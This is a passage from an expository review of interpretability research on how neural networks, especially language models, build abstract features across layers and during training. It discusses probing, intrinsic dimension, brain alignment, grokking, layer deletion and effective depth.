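Both measures are averages, so they can suggest a tidier sequence than the network contains. Suppose a probe's score rises by 10 points at layer 2 and by another 5 at layer 10. The expected layer is (2 × 10 + 10 × 5)/15, or about 4.7, although the score didn't rise at layer 4 or 5. Two tasks can also have averages that are far apart and still use many of the same layers.

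BERT's processing of individual sentences also departed from the average order. Tenney and colleagues found that it often revised a lower-level decision after higher-level information had resolved an ambiguity, which wouldn't happen in a purely serial hierarchy. The revisions show that higher-level features influence lower-level ones, but they don't show that the lower-level ones then affect the output separately.

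In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn used a probe called GridLoc, which takes into account a word's position in the text, the number of training rounds and the random seed, as well as the layer. They found stronger regularities than the ordering by layer and concluded that depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works. This weakens the idea that each layer has its own level of analysis. The weak reading doesn't depend on that idea, because several levels can be present without occupying separate layers.

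### A peak in the middle layers

A probe can detect only the features that a researcher thinks to look for. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, combined probes with a measure that doesn't require choosing features in advance. This measure, a layer's intrinsic dimension, is roughly the number of independent ways its activations vary among similar inputs. A crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it.

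One can estimate the dimension, d, from the distances between neighbouring points. The number of points within a distance r grows as r^d, so a radius that encloses twice as many neighbours is 2^(1/d) times as large. If a point's 20th-nearest neighbour is 1.41 times as far away as its 10th, d is about 2. If it is 1.07 times as far away, d is about 10. Cheng and colleagues combined such ratios over thousands of points and checked that the estimate didn't depend much on how many neighbours they used.

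The researchers studied five language models with 32 layers each: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. The inputs were excerpts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of other text. Each layer represents the last token with 4,096 numbers, but the intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In every model except OPT, it rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. OPT peaked later, at roughly layers 17 to 23. When they shuffled the tokens, the dimension stayed low at every layer, so the peak depends on meaningful text, not just a varied vocabulary.

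Two of the probes tested for surface information, which was the length of a sentence and the words it contained. Their accuracy fell through the peak. Three others tested whether a sentence was grammatically well formed, whether it made sense, and whether it described two events in a plausible order. These generally reached or came close to their best accuracy during the peak, then stayed roughly level. Excerpts that were nearest neighbours at the peak had also been far apart in the input layer.

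After the peak, the words in the sentence generally became easier to read again, while grammar and meaning remained readable, so the late layers hold information at several levels of abstraction. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the words become easier to read because the model is preparing to predict the next word. If so, they belong to what Clancy calls the output side of the network, where an abstract plan regains the detail needed to carry it out. They would not be input details that bypassed the abstract features.

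Models whose peak began at an earlier layer tended to predict text better. The rank correlation between the peak's starting layer and the prediction error was 0.65 across 15 combinations of model and text collection. But these combinations include only five models, which also differ in training data and design.

### Separating rules from words

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies when a model represents a pattern independently of the words in it. The experiment used sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which both follow the rule ABBA but share no words. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a rule and the first three words of a third. There were six rules, all four words long, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

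Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the rule using one vocabulary and tested it on the other, then did the reverse. They trained a second probe to identify the last visible word. In Qwen3-8B, their main model, the rule probe did best in the middle layers, while the word probe did worse in roughly the same layers. They report the same overall pattern in Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and two other Qwen3 models, although the exact layers varied and Gemma's pattern was broader and less regular.

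The rule test is close to Johnston and Fusi's geometric definition of abstraction, which requires a classifier trained under some conditions to work under others. For these rules, the middle layers meet this definition better than the outer ones because they represent a rule in a similar way however it is worded.

However, the word probe doesn't show that the words have disappeared. Zhang and colleagues gave their probes only what each layer adds to the residual stream, Δ_l = h_(l+1) − h_l. If layer 2 adds a "cat" direction and layer 18 adds an "ABBA" direction, both can be present in the stream after layer 18, but only "ABBA" appears in layer 18's contribution. A probe on the whole stream could find "cat" at layer 18 even if that layer did nothing with it. Probing the contributions works well for finding where the model writes a feature, but it understates how many levels of abstraction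 a later layer can read. Cheng and colleagues probed the stream itself, so their probes' falling accuracy on surface information is stronger evidence that this information becomes harder to recover.

Zhang and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two sets of activations have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. The similarity between the two vocabularies rose in the middle layers, which again suggests that these layers organise sequences by rule. This evidence is weaker than the probe's because this test mixed three-word and four-word rules, so shared length could explain some of the similarity.

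Zhang and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension fell in the middle layers, where Cheng and colleagues found a peak. The choice of model probably does not fully explain the difference, since one study included Llama 3 and the other its close successor, Llama 3.1. The inputs were very different. Cheng and colleagues used unrelated excerpts of general text, while Zhang and colleagues recorded up to 30 successive tokens from answers to each of 50 school mathematics problems. States from the same answer may vary in fewer ways. The studies also estimated intrinsic dimension differently, and neither separates these explanations. Intrinsic dimension by itself is therefore a poor measure of abstraction. In both studies, the evidence that the middle layers are abstract comes from the probes.

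### Comparisons with brain activity

Layers can also be compared by how well their activations predict brain activity. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) does this with recordings of people listening to podcasts. Three people listened to about 20 hours each in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, and another nine heard one 30-minute podcast while electrodes recorded activity directly from the brain. The researchers ran the same material through six language models and three speech models, and fitted a linear map from each layer's activations to the brain signals. They scored each layer by the correlation between the map's predictions and the signals in recordings held out from the fitting.

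In the language models, the layer that best matched the brain was between 40% and 70% of the way through the network, while the last layer was always best at the model's own task of predicting the next word. Among the language-model layers, intrinsic dimension had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the fMRI score and 0.83 with the electrode score. Next-word error had weaker correlations with the same scores, at −0.63 and −0.31, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. In the largest Pythia model, both intrinsic dimension and the fMRI score peaked at layer 13, and the electrode score peaked at layer 12.

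High dimension alone doesn't produce the match. When the researchers assigned random features to the same words and increased the number of dimensions, the fMRI correlation levelled off at about 0.04, while model layers with a lower intrinsic dimension scored above 0.1. They also trained one layer of the speech model WavLM to predict fMRI signals better. Its intrinsic dimension rose, and so did the amount of information about meaning that a probe could read from it. This links the three properties more directly than a correlation does, but only in one speech model.

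Areas near the primary auditory cortex, which process basic properties of sound, didn't follow the general pattern. The language models' abstract middle layers did little to improve predictions of activity there, and speech models predicted it much better. The best layer for predicting a brain area therefore depends partly on the level of information that the area processes.

*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) used earlier fMRI results to propose that language models first build abstract features of the text and then turn those features into a prediction. The 2026 results fit this account well. But the linear map to the brain signals is a kind of probe, so the results don't show whether the second phase uses only the abstract features or also the original words.

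*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies and also concludes that intermediate layers have an advantage in matching the brain. One of the studies it covers, by Lin and colleagues, challenges the related claim that larger models match the brain better. They compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and found that the benefit of size shrank or reversed once they controlled for the number of activations. A linear map with more inputs has more ways to fit the data, which is a serious problem when comparing large models with small ones. It is less of a problem when comparing layers of the same model, because they all have the same number of activations.

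### Information that a network doesn't use

A successful probe may also have learned something other than the intended feature. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, studied how eight language models represent the causes of jealousy. They wrote pairs of short stories that differed in one factor, such as whether someone else had done better than the narrator. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next performer either amazes the audience or forgets the words. At each layer, they used the average difference between the two versions' activations as the direction for that factor.

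In the middle and late layers, these directions separated new pairs almost perfectly. Accuracy was unstable in the early layers but occasionally peaked at a very early one. Shou and Guan applied probes from those early layers to later layers, where the probes performed poorly. They suspect the early probes had picked up surface cues, such as sentence length or particular words. In the talent-show pair, for example, the words "amazed" and "awkward" would be enough to tell the versions apart. The cross-layer test doesn't prove this, since a later layer could represent the same factor in a different direction. A more decisive test would use the early probes on their original layers, with new stories in which the cues are removed or reversed.

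Finding the intended feature with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues investigated this by removing attention heads from Gemma 3, starting with those whose activity seemed most involved in combining information. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell faster than when they removed heads at random. This shows that those heads matter, but not that the model uses the rule direction the probe found, because the researchers chose the heads by the strength of their outputs over time, not by using the rule probe.

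For a more direct test, Shou and Guan pushed the activations along each of their directions and measured how the model's jealousy rating changed. The rating shifted when they pushed along the direction for how well the other person had done, or the one for how much the narrator cared about the activity. Pushing along a control direction for the day of the week, extracted in the same way from stories set on a Tuesday or a Thursday, had little effect.

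## How the mix of levels changes during training

Clancy's claim covers mature mappings but not how training produces them. A network might rely on crude features early in training, then either keep them alongside the abstract ones or lose them. Researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights saved at intervals during training, to see which features form first and whether the early ones remain at the end. A feature that remains may be a harmless leftover, so its presence doesn't show that the finished network needs it. A feature can also persist in a changed form, as in backward feature correction, where higher layers improve what lower layers have already learned.

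### Simple statistics come first

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that early in training, an image network behaves much like a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, asked which properties of the images a network uses at each stage. The simplest properties of a class are its low-order statistics, which are its means (how bright each pixel is on average) and its covariances (how pairs of pixels vary together). Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once, and CIFAR-10 images generated without them look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs.

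Refinetti and colleagues trained copies of an 18-layer residual network on real CIFAR-10 photographs and on three imitations of them, then tested every copy on real photographs. The crudest imitation reproduced only each class's means and covariances. The other two came from generative networks and also captured some higher-order statistics. For about 50 training steps, the copy trained on the crudest imitation was as accurate as the one trained on photographs. The copies trained on the better imitations matched the one trained on photographs for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The copies fell behind in the same order in several other network designs, and in a residual network that had already trained on a different image collection.

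This order doesn't have to involve levels of abstraction. Refinetti and colleagues also found it in a single artificial neuron, which has no hierarchy. Suppose the means of two classes differ by 2 in each of two inputs, and the inputs vary independently within each class, with variances of 4 and 1. The neuron first moves towards equal weights, which reflect only the difference in means. It then moves towards weights proportional to the difference in means divided by the variance, 2/4 and 2/1, so the less variable input gets four times the weight. Higher-order statistics adjust the weights again later. The neuron's output is a function of one weighted sum throughout training, so it learns more about the data without building any new features.

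Two networks can also be equally accurate while using different features. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) therefore reversed the test in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. For example, they edited aeroplane pictures so that their means and covariances matched those of frog pictures, while changing the pixels as little as possible. A network that relies on low-order statistics should label the result "frog". After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network labelled more than 40% of such images as the new class, compared with 10% for guessing. The networks became less sensitive to the edits later in training, and this figure often fell below 10%.

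The network may still have its early features after the decline. If the frog-like colours of an edited aeroplane add 1 to its frog score and its wings add 5 to its aeroplane score, the network will label it "aeroplane". The colours still contribute to the output, and they could decide a closer case. A network that had lost its colour features would give the same label, so this test can show when low-order statistics stop dominating but not whether the network still uses them.

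### From word pairs to context

Language models follow a similar order. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that their predictions first match how common each word is, then how often one word follows another, and later become more nuanced. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that this sequence continues to groups of at least five words.

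Belrose and colleagues tested checkpoints of the Pythia language models on artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before it. The models' error on this text fell to a low between 64 and 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. In the largest model, early checkpoints did about equally well throughout a passage, while late ones did better as the passage went on. This suggests that the late checkpoints worked out the statistics from the passage itself rather than returning to the word-pair statistics learned early in training. Good performance on a low-level task is therefore poor evidence that an early feature has survived, because a mature model can perform the task by a more abstract method. In smaller models, the error seemed to rise once more near the end of training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that larger models have enough capacity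 to keep their early features, but did not test this directly.

### Feature building takes up fewer layers

Training also changes where in the network abstract features form. Cheng and Antonello measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways a layer's activations vary, at nine checkpoints of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. Between steps 1,000 and 143,000, the dimension generally rose in every layer, and a peak emerged that eventually settled at layer 13 of 32. They treat the layers up to this peak as the ones that build features, and found that the number of these layers fell as training continued. The layer that best predicted brain activity also moved closer to the input.

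Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in their 2026 brain study. They pointed out that the peak moves during training while the model's design stays the same, so it can't be a fixed by-product of that design. The shift also agrees with their 2024 comparison across models, in which models whose peak started earlier made better predictions.

If the abstract features are ready by layer 13, another 19 layers can use them together with any lower-level information still in the residual stream. This gives the model more layers in which to combine levels, but those layers could just as well use the abstract features alone. Intrinsic dimension doesn't identify the features in a layer, so probing for particular features at the same checkpoints would be a more direct test. Cheng and Antonello's evidence on training also comes from only one model.

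### How abstract directions form

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out exactly how a representation becomes abstract in a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. The inputs differ in two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). The abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between the direction from the average red circle to the average red square and the direction from the average blue circle to the average blue square. If α is 1, the two directions are the same, which is close to Johnston and Fusi's geometric definition of abstraction.

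Let S be the strength of shape in the network's features, and let I be the strength of the interaction, meaning anything specific to a combination such as "red square". The score is then

α = (S − I)/(S + I)

so strengths of 9 and 1 give α = 0.8. Both strengths follow the same equation. If λ is either strength, then

dλ/dt = 2γλxy/(1 + γλ)²

where x is the strength of the same component in the inputs, y is its strength in the targets (the outputs that the network should produce), and γ is larger when training penalises large output weights less. The speed therefore depends on how strongly a concept appears in both the inputs and the targets. Yang and colleagues get this equation by assuming that the output weights always adjust immediately to the current features.

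When λ is small, the denominator is close to 1 and λ grows exponentially at the rate 2γxy. If xy is larger for shape than for the interaction, shape pulls far ahead and α can come close to 1. When λ is large, its growth slows to about 2xy/(γλ), so λ increases roughly as √(xy·t). The interaction then partly catches up. If r is the interaction's xy divided by shape's, the ratio I/S settles at √r, and the score ends at

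α = (1 − √r)/(1 + √r)

For example, suppose the interaction is half as strong as shape in the inputs. If the network learns separate labels for shape and colour, the targets contain no interaction, so r = 0 and α ends at 1. If it learns a different label for each of the four combinations, the interaction is as strong as shape in the targets, so r = 0.5 and α ends at about 0.17.

When r is less than 1, α can rise above its final value before falling back, so more training can make a representation less abstract. Smaller starting weights bring the maximum closer to 1 and keep α there longer, so a real training run might stop before the decline. The final α also depends on depth. If the interaction-to-shape ratio is 0.5 in the inputs and 0.02 in the targets, the last hidden layer ends at α = 0.82 in a network with one hidden layer and at 0.94 in a network with eight.

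Several of these predictions held in small residual image networks trained on coloured shapes. Larger starting weights lowered the maximum α, and α ended higher in later layers and in deeper networks. The theory fits less well for rectified linear units, because α then depends more on the inputs and can end below 1 even when the targets contain no interaction. α measures how consistently a layer represents shape, so it doesn't show whether lower-level features reach the output by another route.

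### A memorised solution that disappears

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

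Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the finished network uses. It treats each number as an angle and represents a and b by sines and cosines, which it combines using identities such as

cos w(a + b) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The network then scores each possible answer c by cos w(a + b − c), which is largest when c is correct. It does this at five frequencies w and adds the results. A wrong answer may score well at one frequency, but only the correct answer gets the maximum score at all five.

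Knowing the five frequencies let Nanda and colleagues track both solutions through training. They measured the "restricted loss", which is the error after keeping only the parts of the output at those frequencies, to see how well the general method works alone. They also measured the "excluded loss", which is the error on the training pairs after removing those parts, to see how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

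| Phase | Epochs | Error on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Most of the general method is therefore in place before accuracy on unseen pairs improves. The improvement is delayed because the memorised solution adds noise that hides the general method's answers, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains. The network removes the memorised solution in a cleanup phase, which depends on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The sum of the squared weights dropped sharply in this phase, and the network did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

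*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats the process as a competition between the two solutions. The general one achieves the same training accuracy with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it trains further on a much smaller dataset. Whether the general solution replaces the memorised one therefore depends on the amount of data and the penalty on weights, not only on how abstract it is.

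In the finished network, removing everything except the five frequencies from the output reduced the error by 70%, so what remained of the other components was slightly harmful. Removing the bypass around the MLP layer left accuracy unchanged. The network therefore fits the weak reading, since it builds the sum out of simpler sines and cosines, but is a counterexample to the middle reading as a general rule. However, the network is very small and its task has an exact rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. They could miss a temporary method that used other features.

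### Word-pair statistics that survive

In a transformer with no layers, the direct route from input to output is the whole model. An embedding matrix W_E turns the current word into a list of numbers, and an unembedding matrix W_U turns that list into a score for every possible next word. Elhage and colleagues showed that the product W_U·W_E can at best approximate the logarithms of the word-pair probabilities. With one layer of attention, earlier words can adjust these scores, so "York" might score even higher after "New" if "Yankees" appeared earlier in the text. The product W_U·W_E also appears in the equations for every larger transformer, but other parts of those models predict some of the word pairs, so the product mainly accounts for the rest.

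Larger trained models can still predict word pairs, though not by the direct route alone. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to about a billion parameters for small sets of weights that could predict word pairs with all the others set to zero. The search selected which trained weights to keep without changing them. In the largest Pythia model, 0.17% of the non-embedding weights produced errors that correlated at 0.96 with those of a true word-pair model, compared with 0.63 for the full model.

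The first MLP layer contained more of these weights than any other layer. Chang and Bergen never removed the embeddings, so the direct route was always available. Accurate word-pair prediction still required millions of other weights in most models, which suggests that the direct route doesn't contain enough of the information. In the largest GPT-2 model they tested, the first layer rotated the activations by 56 degrees from the input embeddings and reduced their angle to the final activations from 71 to 46 degrees. So after one layer, the residual stream already resembles a rough prediction of the next word.

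The word-pair weights also persisted through training. In the largest Pythia model, they worked best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to word-pair statistics. A set of 500,000 weights had a correlation of 0.949 at that point and 0.919 at step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly reuses these weights for more nuanced predictions.

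The search could create word-pair subnetworks instead of finding them, since it also produced them in models with random weights, although with lower correlations. Removing the subnetwork's weights provides better evidence that the trained model uses them. Without these weights, models repeated a single common token, while removing an equally large random set had almost no effect. But later layers depend on the first layer's output, so removing these weights also damages the more abstract features. The result therefore doesn't establish that word-pair information reaches the output separately, as the middle reading requires.

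Word-pair statistics may survive because no general rule makes them redundant. The rule for modular addition gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, so a table of memorised answers adds nothing, and weight decay penalises the network for keeping it. A language model can't use grammar to predict which surname follows a particular first name, so it still benefits from storing that association. If so, whether low-level solutions survive depends on the task.

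## What happens when layers are skipped or removed

Removing a layer tests what the output depends on more directly than a probe does, and residual networks make this easy. Replacing h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l) with h_(l+1) = h_l deletes what the layer adds and leaves the rest of the stream intact. But one layer can contain several levels of abstraction. AlexNet's third layer had almost equal numbers of texture and object detectors, so deleting a layer like that would remove several levels at once. Layer removal is therefore better evidence about how layers depend on one another than about which levels the output uses.

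### Deleting blocks from an image network

Veit and colleagues used CIFAR-10 photographs to train a residual network with 110 layers in 54 blocks and a 15-layer version of VGG, which has no bypasses. Deleting any single layer from VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a block from the residual network made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where the damage was modest.

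When Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks, the error rose smoothly. It was still around 20% after 10 deletions but much higher after 20. Swapping random pairs of blocks, which puts later transformations before earlier ones, also raised the error gradually. This residual network therefore doesn't behave like a strict hierarchy, in which each block would need the features that the previous one had just built, and a single deletion or swap should ruin everything above it.

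Each VGG layer replaces its input instead of adding to it, so deleting a layer gives the next one activations in a format it wasn't trained on. That would cause a collapse even if the layers didn't build more abstract representations, so VGG's collapse doesn't show that it is a strict hierarchy.

Deletion also removes a much larger share of long paths than of short ones. If a researcher deletes d of n blocks, the fraction of paths of length x that survive is C(n−d, x)/C(n, x), where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. After 10 of 54 blocks are deleted, 34% of the 5-block paths survive, but only 10% of the 10-block paths and 0.04% of the 27-block paths. The network's resilience suggests it relies mostly on shorter paths.

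Veit and colleagues found further evidence for this in the gradient, which training uses to adjust each weight. When they sent it backwards along single paths, it shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through. After they accounted for the number of paths of each length, almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that the paths were about this short. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%.

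However, these paths are short only compared with the whole network. They are 10 to 34 layers deep, and most of the describable neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer were already object detectors. A network that depends on such paths could still use highly abstract features.

### The two halves of a language model

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether deeper language models build higher-level features or just spread the same work over more layers. They mainly studied the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Most of the main results come from only 10 random problems from GSM8K, a set of school math questions, but the same patterns appeared in other Llama models and, less strongly, in most of the Qwen 3 models they tested.

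They first measured the length of each layer's contribution relative to the length of the stream it is added to, ‖f_l(h_l)‖/‖h_l‖. This ratio dropped sharply near the middle of the network and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline is normal, because the stream grows as layers add to it. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to the sum so far, the stream would have length 2 after 4 layers and 8 after 64, so the ratio would fall from 1/2 to 1/8. That decline would be gradual, so it doesn't explain the sharp drop near the middle.

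The direction of the contributions changed at the same point. Csordás and colleagues calculated the cosine of the angle between each contribution and the stream. A value near 0 suggests that the layer is adding a new feature, a negative value suggests that it is erasing something, and a positive value suggests that it is strengthening what is already there. The values were negative for much of the first half and switched abruptly to positive around the middle. However, this measure can miss new features. If the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (−1, 3), the cosine is −0.32, which looks like erasure even though most of the addition is new.

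Researchers got more direct evidence by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the contributions of all later layers changed, keeping the largest change across tokens and problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a large effect on later layers, while skipping one in the second half had little. Yet the second-half layers mattered about as much as the others for the model's current prediction. They seem to adjust that prediction mostly independently of one another.

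Another version of the test skipped a layer only up to a certain point in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Attention can carry information forward from earlier tokens, so a useful intermediate result should affect later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens also began to converge on the final prediction at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next token. They recorded the largest effect rather than the average, so averaging could not hide a few strong interactions, but a test on 10 problems could still miss a computation that the model rarely uses.

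The second half has the parallel structure that the middle reading requires, because many contributions reach the output without passing through one another. But those contributions could all be at the same level of abstraction.

Csordás and colleagues also looked for composition in problems with several steps. If each step needs the result of the one before, later steps should take place in later layers. They used questions that require a known number of facts and mathematics problems of graded difficulty, with 20 examples at each level, and calculated a depth score:

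d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

Here e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. The score didn't rise with the number of steps or with difficulty. However, it leaves out effects on the current token, which is the one late layers mainly affect. If the model completed the last step in its late layers just before answering, the score would hardly reflect it.

Researchers tested how long the answer in individual examples depended on a particular token by replacing that token's activations at a given layer with an average. In an arithmetic problem, every number mattered until about the middle of the network, including numbers needed only for later steps. A model that worked through the calculation in order would have needed those numbers for longer. This is evidence against the idea that models generally compose answers step by step, although researchers have traced two-hop reasoning through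 the layers on particular prompts.

Finally, they compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. They trained a linear map from every layer of the smaller model to every layer of the larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponded roughly to layer 24 of the large one. If the large model had used its 20 extra layers to build higher levels on the same base, layer 14 of the small model should have matched layer 14 of the large one, and the large model's top layers should have been hard to predict from the small model.

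This comparison covers only one pair of models, and it could miss a small but important new feature. If a feature accounts for 1% of the squared length of the activations, a map that omits it completely can still have an error of only 10%.

Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers mostly gathered information independently, and the model began to combine that information across tokens at around layer 40. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic were another exception, because they used more depth for later steps. The limited composition in large language models may therefore come from what they learn to do and not from the transformer design alone. Depth is still useful, since deeper models scored higher in a comparison of 132 language models, even after controlling for width.

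### Do harder predictions use more layers?

Effective depth is the layer after which a network mostly adjusts its prediction instead of computing new features. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured it in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using three definitions:

- the layer where the cosine between contribution and stream switches from negative to positive
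- the layer where the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between the logit lens's prediction and the final one, falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the logit lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 30%

The table gives the results as fractions of total depth. Each cell lists them for three tasks, from easiest to hardest: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending to an everyday description), GSM8K, and AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition for high-school students).

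| Instruction-tuned model | Cosine switch | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.61, 0.75, 0.71 | 0.79, 0.82, 0.86 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.86 |
| 7B | 0.64, 0.75, 0.68 | 0.93, 0.93, 0.93 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 |
| 14B | 0.58, 0.69, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 |
| 32B | 0.69, 0.73, 0.69 | 0.95, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.97, 0.95, 0.95 |

Harder tasks barely changed the effective depth. Training on long written reasoning also made little difference, which suggests that reasoning models improve by writing more tokens rather than by using more layers for each one.

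However, the three definitions give different effective depths. For the 32B model on GSM8K, the cosine switches at layer 46 of 64, but the top-five overlap doesn't pass 30%, or one and a half tokens out of five, until layer 60. So from layer 46 to layer 60, the model is refining its prediction according to the cosine, but has hardly formed one according to the overlap. The logit lens may be part of the reason, because it works badly on layers that store information in a different format from the last one. The measures can also be erratic. The KL definition puts one 1.5B reasoning model's effective depth at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layer 20 on HellaSwag and 24 on AIME. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability.

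*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that easier predictions need fewer layers. It uses the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first applies a trained correction to each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, words such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, whereas nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. For facts with three-token answers, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12.

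The result for "the" is weaker evidence than it seems. In the first layer, more than 75% of the top predictions are among the ten most common tokens, and later layers change about 80% of those predictions. A layer that always predicted "the" would be right whenever the final answer was "the", even though it ignored the context. The three-token facts are better evidence because "City" is not a default guess. Predicting it after "New York" requires only local word statistics, while predicting "New" requires information about where the Statue of Liberty is. A language model may therefore use several levels of abstraction over the course of a text, even if each token depends mainly on one.

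The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Suppose easy tokens settle at layer 5 and hard ones at layer 20. If 60% of the tokens are easy in the solution to an easy problem and 50% are easy in the solution to a hard one, the averages are layer 11 and layer 12.5. Averaging over whole answers, as Hu and colleagues did, can therefore almost hide a difference of 15 layers between individual tokens. The remaining dispute is whether a harder reasoning step uses more layers within a single token.

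Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, tested this with short stories about families. Each question required combining between 2 and 10 relationships, and every answer was a single token. For example, if Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier when there were few relationships to combine than when there were many. Most smaller models showed little difference.

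The effect was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models after Curth and colleagues retrained all their weights on the task. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. When the researchers made only small changes to the attention weights, answers emerged at similar depths for short and long chains. So difficulty can affect how much depth a model uses for one token, but the effect seems limited in ordinary language models. Any extra layers a model does use may add more steps of the same kind rather than higher levels of abstraction.

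### Similar layers and distinct levels

To compare layers, Liu and colleagues measured how far each one turns the residual stream, using the angle between h_l and h_(l+1). In the 24-layer Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers in between each turned it by roughly the same angle, around 26 degrees. For the other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, the stream stopped changing early. If depth were mainly compositional, the stream should have stopped changing early for many easy tokens. This result doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues, because the stream can keep turning after the top prediction has settled.

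In deeper models, the average turn shrank roughly in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of layers, and neighbouring changes pointed in only weakly related directions. Both results match ensemble averaging. Liu and colleagues also fitted the loss of about 200 language models as a constant plus separate terms for width, depth and data. The depth term had an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the 1 expected from averaging and far from the 3 expected from fully trained refinement. But the wider models were generally also deeper, which makes the width and depth terms hard to separate.

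Small networks trained to imitate a 128-layer one are also evidence of averaging. When the larger network had independent weights in each layer, the small networks' layers made changes of similar size, as in language models. These changes shrank as 1/L and were nearly at right angles to those of neighbouring layers. The 1/L scaling alone would be weaker evidence, because the exponent also stayed near 1 for 40,000 steps when the larger network's layers shared weights and its output was very confident, which slowed training.

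Liu and colleagues say that no single account explains everything. The first and last layers behave differently from the middle ones, and a few tokens stop early. The angles also measure how much the stream changes, but not what changes in it. Two layers could each turn it by 26 degrees, one adding information about grammar and the other about meaning.

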